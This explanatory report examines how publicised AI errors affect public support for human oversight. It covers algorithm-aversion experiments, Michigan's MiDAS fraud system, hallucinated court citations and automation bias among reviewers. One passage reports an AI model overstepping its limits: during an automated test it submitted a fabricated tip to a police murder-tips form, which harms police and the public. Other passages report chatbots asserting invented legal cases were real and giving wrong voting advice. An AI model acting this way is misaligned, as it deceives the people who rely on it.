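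An experiment on oversight rules would need at least three groups, all answering the same question about a rule. One would first read about an AI failure, another about a similar failure by a person, and the third about neither. The experiment needs the human-failure group because a story like Tammy Dobbs's may make people want a second check on all benefits decisions, including those made by people.

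## Experiments in which people work with an AI that errs

Few people read an AI system's error rate. Most people learn about its mistakes by using it, so researchers have also run experiments in which people watch an algorithm get things wrong and then decide whether to rely on it.

Experiments on trust help to explain support for oversight only if people's experience of one tool shapes their opinions about what organisations should be allowed to do. People can lose trust in a tool without wanting a rule for everyone. Someone who stops trusting a navigation app, for example, can ignore it and doesn't need a law. A job applicant who trusts AI with everything else may still want a human to check the program that screens their CV, because they have no way to avoid being screened.

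### Algorithm aversion

Statistical formulas often predict better than human experts, yet many people prefer the experts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing either make the same mistake. This tendency is now known as algorithm aversion.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first went through 15 students and saw how far off the model had been, how far off they had been, or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would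 determine their pay for the next ten students.

People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as large in two studies where people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Even so, in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives exact figures for the larger airline study, which had 1,036 participants.

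| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 54% |
| Their own forecasts and errors | 60% |
| The model's forecasts and errors | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

Watching the model err reduced the share of participants who chose it from 57% to 43%, while seeing their own errors made no clear difference. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, so bad luck doesn't explain the drop. In the first study, participants who had watched only the model were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed.

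These results support the idea that seeing errors turns people against algorithms. But participants who had watched the model were about equally confident in its forecasts and their own, and most still chose their own, so many must have based their choice on something other than expected accuracy.

The last study is the most relevant to oversight, where the human in charge is usually somebody else. Its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. As in the other studies, seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it. But people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, so part of the aversion in the other studies probably came from participants' faith in their own judgment.

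More than two in five people in the airline study still chose the model after watching it err, so the effect was not overwhelming. The errors in these studies were ordinary forecasting misses, so the results can't show how people react to a chatbot's stranger mistakes, such as invented facts or absurd answers.

### An algorithm that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for ways to make people accept an imperfect algorithm. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule the model on 10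 of the 20 students.

The second arrangement, a limited power to override the model, more than doubled people's acceptance of a model they knew was imperfect. The simplest explanation is that people expected to correct the model's mistakes. If so, they should have cared how much they could correct.

A second study with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When people could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, and the differences among these three were small enough to be due to chance. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by 2 at most, and people allowed that much moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than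 greater control.

The public may value the power to override an AI even when that power corrects few errors. A law that lets a clerk reverse automated decisions could reassure people even if the clerk rarely reverses any, or reverses the wrong ones. The law's popularity would then be weak evidence of whether it works. Control improved accuracy in these experiments, but mainly because it made people more willing to use the model instead of their own less accurate forecasts.

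Two differences limit the comparison with oversight laws. The participants could adjust forecasts themselves, whereas most oversight rules give direct control to a doctor, official or employee rather than to the person affected. The participants also had money at stake, not their own medical treatment or liberty.

In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of another participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them, so the wish for control isn't specific to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues believe this is because participants expected both the algorithm and the other person to make mistakes.

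Replications have mostly supported the main result. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals using a model that was off by about 80 bikes, when average demand was 190. People were again more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, by up to 50 bikes. An earlier replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, only partly confirmed the effect.

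Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how factors such as the time of day and the weather affected the model's predictions. The charts did not significantly affect whether people chose the model. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but control clearly did more than explanation to make people accept a model that they knew would err.

Some participants used their control well. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Each participant made only 20 predictions, so some of them will have beaten it by luck.

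### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found that people prefer advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged those earlier guesses.

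The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163, and then changed to 152 would score 9/20, or 0.45. The average score was also 0.45 for advice from the algorithm, compared with 0.30 for the same advice from people.

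People also preferred algorithmic advice in less mathematical tasks. When they predicted the chart positions of songs, they gave an average weight of 0.37 to advice from an algorithm and 0.21 to advice from people. When they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. In a further experiment, 39 of 52 participants chose to hear from an algorithm rather than another participant. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 academic researchers, who on average predicted that people would rely more on the human advice.

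The "aversion" and "appreciation" findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups of the 2015 studies also chose the algorithm more often than the human. Appreciation was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave less weight to the algorithm than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

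Participants in the advice experiments also kept the final say, so there was a human in the loop. They could accept the algorithm's figure, ignore it or settle somewhere in between. A person can value an algorithm's advice highly and still not want it to decide alone. That would fit the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans, in which most people wanted both AI and a human involved.

### When people prefer the human

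*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies recorded more than 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision. People preferred the AI only when they thought that it was more capable than a human and that the decision did not need to be tailored to the individual. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses.

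Errors affect the first of these conditions, because seeing an AI fail can make it seem less capable. But the second condition means that even a flawless record would not be enough. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says that people see themselves as unique and doubt that an AI can grasp their personal situation, however much data it has learned from. This objection may be contingent, if people are worried about wrong diagnoses, or non-contingent, if better accuracy wouldn't remove it. Many oversight laws cover these personal decisions, so support for the laws could persist as AI improves.

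Another analysis suggests the average aversion is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than one to the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that resistance is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it.

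A difference this small can't by itself explain the very large majorities who want humans involved in important decisions. But the average covers many consumer products, and aversion to an AI that denies parole could be much stronger.

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economics experiments, mainly from 2020 to 2026, and found that people reject some useful systems and rely too much on some bad ones. He found no general tendency to distrust algorithms or to defer to them. He adds that resistance to AI isn't always a mistake, because it can express a principled concern about dignity or human agency.

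### The task, the size of the error and its timing

Many AI systems now do several jobs, some much better than others. A sensible user would judge each job separately, at least if the jobs are unrelated. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people do this.

The 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much extra water two imaginary crops needed. For one crop, participants received a simple rule that made them fairly accurate. The other crop was harder to predict, and they had to work out their own rule. They could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. Depending on the group, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one.

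When the AI erred on the hard crop, people became less willing to use it for the easy one, even though its predictions for that crop were as good as before. But when it erred on the easy crop, people became more willing to use it for the hard one, perhaps because they came to see it as a specialist.

The first result resembles algorithmic transference, except that people generalised from one task to another within the same system. The second result is the opposite. A chatbot that miscounts the mugs in a picture may therefore lead some users to trust it less as a legal adviser and others to trust it more. It isn't safe to assume that every visible error lowers trust in everything the system does.

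Erlei and colleagues also compared small, constant errors with large, rare ones and found moderate evidence that people left more of the hard predictions to the AI when its errors were small and constant. This was apparently because almost nobody could make a perfect prediction in that version of the task, which made participants less sure of themselves. People's reaction to an AI's errors thus depends partly on how well they think they could do the job.

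The timing of an error can also matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a series of 14 images that an AI had classified. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Except in the control groups, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about a harmless image. The mistake came first, last or at a random point in the series, and was either serious or minor.

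The AI was equally accurate for everyone who saw a mistake, but their trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was. The order of the images mattered especially in the social media setting, where less was at stake. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by making sessions end on correct answers.

Researchers don't agree on which errors reduce trust the most. In one earlier experiment with robots, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than an early one, while in another, severe errors reduced trust more at the beginning. The image experiment had too few people in each group to resolve this, with about 23 in each of 16 groups. Still, two people who have used equally reliable systems can clearly end up with different levels of trust. A survey that asks how much people trust AI is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they have encountered.

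### Working for an algorithm

A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether experience with an algorithm changes people's opinions about public policy. The researchers recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid jobs, and surveyed them in three waves. In all, 1,502 workers completed the final survey.

The first survey asked workers whether they supported using an algorithm instead of a human for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and choosing where police should patrol. It also offered them further work: cataloguing short texts for $1, and a more prestigious job rating comments for $3.

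Three days later, workers learned which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen them for it. Those who did not get the better job read that the decision-maker had found them less suitable. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the jobs and the decision-makers at random, and the work was the same in both jobs.

The experiment also varied the content of the work. Each worker read eight expert comments and rated how positive or negative they were. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly about the benefits of AI, mostly about its risks, or about fashion trends. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer invited the workers to take a survey that repeated the policy questions.

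Being managed by the algorithm did not change support for AI in public policy. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale and could easily be chance. Whether the algorithm had given the worker good or bad news made no difference, even when the researchers asked immediately after the job.

About 73% of the workers with an algorithmic boss correctly identified it in the final survey. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it than those with a human boss. Some who complained blamed the technology, including one who wrote, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes." The experience therefore affected how people felt and behaved towards this algorithm, but did not change their views on whether governments should use others.

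Reading about AI changed those views. Favourable comments raised support by about 0.04 on the same scale, and the effect was still there days later. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI in deciding where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on opinions about parole and restraining orders, where support for AI was lowest to begin with.

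Workers also responded to comments that went against their existing views. Sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading about its benefits, and people who had favoured AI became less so after reading about its risks. Reading about the risks made little difference to sceptics, who may have known about them already.

Workers also said which comment they had found most convincing. Among those who read about benefits, the most common answer was AI's accuracy (26%). Only 7% named its potential to be more consistent than emotional or tired people. Among those who read about risks, the most common answers were racial discrimination (25.5%) and the use of data about groups to judge individuals (23%). Arguments about accuracy and concerns about fairness can thus both shift opinion on whether to use AI.

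The experiment is a limited test of whether errors lead people to want oversight. A worker who missed out on a $3 job had no proof that the algorithm was wrong, and little money was at stake. The survey asked about replacing human decision-makers with algorithms, so a worker who opposed this could have wanted human review, a ban or something else. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, and people who have since used chatbots for years may connect their own experience with policy more readily.

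The researchers suggest that workers may not have seen a connection between a small online job and parole or food stamps. The workers might apply a bad experience only to similar decisions, such as hiring by government agencies. If so, someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI might come to favour human review of loans but not of medical scans. People who have never been wrongly refused could still change their minds after reading about someone who was, so news coverage might influence policy opinions even if private frustration with a chatbot may not.

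## What followed publicised AI failures

In several well-known cases, a rule requiring human review followed news coverage of an AI failure. Other failures led to compensation, a software fix or a change in how a company tests its products. The failures also involved different technologies. One of the worst came from fixed rules that officials had written, with no machine learning, although people often call any automated decision "AI".

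### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program decide who had committed benefit fraud. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the program, known as MiDAS, compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. Anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post was judged guilty of intentional fraud by default. So was anyone who picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages.

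Patti Jo Cahoo, for example, claimed benefits for about six months of 2013. Ten months after the benefits ended, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cahoo said she never saw it. A year later the agency found her guilty of fraud for not answering, and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

Other accusations came from bad arithmetic. If an employer supplied only quarterly wages, the agency spread them evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks, and so to have worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the method had caused 72% of the false findings the agency had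 reversed so far that year.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied, and it had no way to judge whether a person had lied, which separates fraud from a mistake. Anyone who read the rules could therefore have predicted its errors, unlike a chatbot's inventions.

FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes the local television station's year of reports on innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and the critical state audit of the unemployment agency that followed. Residents sued. In December 2016, Congressman Sander Levin called the error rate "outrageous" and demanded a second look at every automated finding, Michigan Public (2016) reported. By then the agency had reviewed 22,427 of these findings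 and overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The agency had already switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and given the job to trained staff. Two months later, a Republican legislator introduced a bill to make human review compulsory. It passed in December 2016 by 108 votes to 0 in the House and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016). Under the House-passed text of the Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4982*, the agency may not base a fraud finding "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional.

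The same bill requires the agency to have weekly wage figures from the employer before finding fraud based on unreported earnings. This corrects the faulty arithmetic and would have prevented many false accusations even if a computer had kept making the decisions. The human review requirement addresses a different problem, the program's inability to judge intent.

Human involvement had not been enough to prevent false accusations under the old system. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the full review reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. The investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how many errors they caught. Staff could also apply the same logic trees as the computer.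 A consulting firm that recommended averaging wages had also advised the agency to have an examiner review the program's recommendations, but it wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

In most of the reversals, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The 93% and 85% figures are therefore mainly rates of wrongful fraud findings and do not mean that MiDAS was wrong about the overpayment in nearly every case.

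Michigan also paid compensation. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in December the governor signed laws that reduced fraud penalties and gave accused people more access to advocates (Associated Press, 2017). The state fought a separate lawsuit until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could claim damages, then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) notes that the state had acknowledged failing to have a human double-check the computer's conclusions.

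### Dutch childcare benefits and Californian health insurance

From the start, civil servants in the Netherlands reviewed the childcare benefit applications that the tax authority's self-learning model selected. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the system gave these reviewers no information about why it had rated an application as high-risk. The authority also made parents repay all of their benefits over small paperwork mistakes, a policy that would have been just as harsh if the model had been perfectly accurate.

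Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each and later opened a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use. A new human review requirement was a less obvious remedy here than in Michigan, because civil servants had already reviewed the model's selections and Article 22 of the GDPR restricted fully automated decisions.

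The American debate about automation in health insurance also began with a system that involved human reviewers. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had used a simple matching rule to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine care.

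A lawsuit filed later that year against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerned a program that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth denied that the program makes coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the program's error rate, because few patients appeal and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to.

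The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored California's 2024 law requiring a clinician's decision. Doctors see wrongful refusals first-hand, but they also have a professional interest in keeping such decisions for themselves, so their support fits both the argument from error and the argument from job protection. The law requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and the treating doctor's recommendation, not just sign the decision, and a reviewer who spends a second on each case could not do this properly.

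### Invented citations in court

Fake legal citations are the clearest example of AI error leading to a human oversight requirement. In *AI in Government*, a presentation to Colorado legislators, Harris (2025) describes the first famous case, a 2023 lawsuit against the airline Avianca in which a lawyer relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge he hadn't known that ChatGPT's content could be false, and that he had asked it whether the cases were real, to which it had answered yes.

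The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to spread widely and warn other lawyers off. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this assumption naive because many more cases had followed. By the end of 2025, courts around the world had issued an estimated 712 decisions about hallucinated material, about 90% of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The estimate comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported that the database listed 2,184 cases by October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

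Charlotin nevertheless found that such cases have decreased in 2026, which he credits to greater awareness and better models, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a total that tripled in less than ten months. Many of the added decisions may be older, or may concern 2025 filings on which courts have only recently ruled. The database also omits invented citations that no court noticed.

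Judges responded with rules, some of which explicitly cite AI error as the reason. In *In re* (2025), the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel began its order by stating that AI platforms "do not provide the necessary guarantees of accuracy and reliability" for legal writing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires everyone who helps to draft a filing with AI to certify that a human has reviewed the AI's text for accuracy and that the cited cases exist. A federal court in eastern Texas extended its verification duty from people without a lawyer to everyone after seeing more filings with unchecked AI content, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Connecticut's state judges adopted a similar requirement and threatened sanctions that could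 end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

In February 2026, judges on the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, found that a filing in an immigration case cited a decision that did not exist. They blamed the probable use of AI "without adequate review", according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026). In November the court announced that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027 it can punish violations by striking out documents, dismissing appeals or imposing fines. Henderson describes the rule as unprecedented for a federal appeals court.

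Public opinion played no evident part in this. The judges who encountered the errors made rules for their own courts. The rules build on the existing duty of American lawyers to read the cases they cite. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases turned out to be invented. In February 2026 the judge ruled against his client by default, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The judge objected to the lawyer's repeated refusal to verify the results, not to the use of AI in legal research.

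Citations are unusually well suited to human review. A person who looks up a real case will almost never conclude that it doesn't exist, so the reviewer's rate of wrongful reversals, *f* in the earlier formula, is close to zero. Checking therefore reduces errors even if the AI rarely makes any. Deciding whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes more judgment. Output from specialised research tools still needs checking too. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which these tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, and also mentions a new Florida rule on verifying citations.

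Courts responded differently to the same kind of error. Some required human review, one nearly banned AI, and others ended up with no new rule. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule on AI and decided against it. Judge Fuentes withdrew his own order because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. A federal court in North Carolina made lawyers certify that they had not used AI to prepare a brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

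Judges make these mistakes as well. Harris notes that two federal judges admitted in October 2025 that their offices had used AI to draft court documents containing fake quotations and fictional litigants. The verification rules cover documents that parties submit to a court but not those the court writes.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Harris distinguishes pre-2023 automated systems from general-purpose AI such as chatbots. He says the older systems had defined data, reproducible results and reasoning that investigators could trace, so established procedures controlled their failures. Chatbots have none of these advantages and can also make up a plausible explanation afterwards. He recommends that governments use only explainable systems for important decisions.

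The Michigan case supports only part of this argument. Investigators could trace the faulty logic, and legislators could write a provision to correct it. But the system ran for nearly two years before the agency stopped it, and some victims waited until 2024 for a court to approve their compensation. Traceable rules help once somebody examines them, but many of the people MiDAS accused learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline for an appeal had passed.

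The distinction also affects what the public should conclude from a scandal. A fixed rule repeats its mistake in every similar case, so officials can remove the mistake by changing the rule. A chatbot's invented citation may not recur when someone asks the same question again, and no single line of code explains it, so somebody has to check each output. Chatbots may need supervision, but MiDAS is poor evidence of that because its errors came from fixed rules.

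### Failures that led to fixes and refunds

Organisations often respond to a publicised failure by repairing the system or paying for the damage. New York City's official chatbot told businesses that landlords could refuse tenants who receive rental assistance, which is illegal in the city, and that restaurant owners could take their workers' tips. According to Harris, people immediately called for the city to take it down. Matt Fraser, the official in charge, said that this made little sense and that the city had patched the chatbot two weeks later. The chatbot now redirects questions outside its scope. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee after a researcher noticed that its report on the welfare system cited sources that did not exist.

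Wrong answers about voting have attracted publicity in two American election cycles. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers questioned five language models and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. When asked where to vote in a part of Philadelphia, Google's Gemini replied that no such precinct existed. The Associated Press' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports these results, along with Anthropic's promise of a new feature to provide accurate voting information.

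NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published the day before the midterm elections, reports on a larger test in which researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

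Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. The 2024 and 2026 tests used different questions and standards, so the fall from over half to about 14% is not a reliable measure of progress.

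Human review before each answer would be impractical for a chatbot that replies to millions of people within seconds. People who learn about these errors might still want human oversight of AI, but the suitable remedies are better data, a link to the official election website, or a refusal to answer. It is too early to know whether the 2026 findings will lead to legislation.

In the second case from 2026, an AI model submitted a false tip to police. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The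 Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step for future ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company also said it was changing the model's training. No new law required these changes. Having a person approve each form before submission would probably have prevented the false tip, but instructing the model not to submit forms might have done so too.

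### From single cases to general claims

These histories show that an AI failure can lead to a human oversight requirement, along with some of the steps in between. They are much weaker evidence that public opinion is one of those steps. No pollster appears to have asked people in Michigan, the Netherlands or California about human review both before and after the scandal there. The Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023 come closest, but they can't isolate the effect of any one failure. Michigan's unanimous votes suggest that legislators expected little opposition, which is compatible with either strong public demand or public indifference.

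The cases also can't show how often errors lead to rules, because they are well known only for having become scandals. Suppose that five failures have ended in a human review requirement. That would be one in ten if newspapers had reported 50 failures in all, but one in a thousand if they had reported 5,000. Failures that nobody discovered would lower the share further.

It is also uncertain what would have happened without the publicity. Michigan's agency restored human decisions more than a year before the legislature required them, and long before ChatGPT, lawyers had a duty to read the cases they cited. To estimate the effect of AI errors on rules, researchers would need to start with a broad list of reported failures, including minor ones, and track each for several years. They would also need to compare these failures with similar scandals in which people made all the mistakes.

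## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

People who support oversight because AI makes mistakes must believe that a human reviewer would catch those mistakes. Participants in the disability benefits study by Longoni and colleagues expected far fewer errors when a person had the final say. Researchers have tested whether reviewers catch errors, mostly by giving people deliberately wrong AI advice and measuring how much of the error they correct.

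### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for four correct answers and 2 for one. Teachers read that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, with the source assigned at random, and then gave their own mark.

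The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Wrong mark | Average gap if a colleague gave it | Average gap if an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

On average, teachers removed roughly half of the error from harsh marks and less from lenient ones, even with the correct answers in front of them. Some teachers may have corrected the mark completely while others left it unchanged.

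The AI label made a difference only when the suggested mark was too harsh. In that case, it widened the gap between teachers' marks and the fair mark by 0.2 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds raised the estimate to 0.3 points, or 22%. But teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark, so most of the problem was not specific to AI. Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about the fair mark, because no group graded the same work without first seeing a suggested mark.

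On average, the teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one and were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, but "distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A person can support oversight because they know AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch them.

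It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings teachers gave the AI's ability even in the harsh case. The experiment also differed from ordinary marking. Teachers graded one exercise, and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some may not have tried very hard. On the other hand, they had a list of which answers were correct, which teachers do not usually get.

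### How automation bias works

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. It typically develops in stages:

1. The reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion, and starts from that answer.
2. Checking takes effort, and an answer that looks plausible seems to need less of it.
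3. The AI is usually right, so skipping a check rarely has visible consequences, and the reviewer checks less the next time.
4. When the AI does make an error, the reviewer is no longer looking for one.

There is evidence for several of these stages. Doctors who saw an AI's suggestion before making their own judgment were more likely to defer to it, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola found that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors, he writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability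 Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated a much smaller share of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

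| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working product, so the percentages don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in hospitals.

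Reviewers can miss an AI's errors even when they see contrary evidence. In experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, an AI wrongly predicted that some fictitious patients would respond strongly to a treatment and others weakly. Doctors then treated the patients and saw that results did not differ between the two groups. In one experiment, the treatment had no effect. The doctors still failed to notice the AI's error, and did no better than members of the public in an earlier study, Digital Health Insights reports.

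### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Reviewers have less reason to look for errors as an AI improves. If a check takes five minutes and one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer comes across an error about every 50 minutes. If one in 100 is wrong, the average gap between errors is more than eight hours. If one in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 61% chance that a reviewer's first 500 cases contain no errors, in which case the reviewer could not learn from them what an error looks like.

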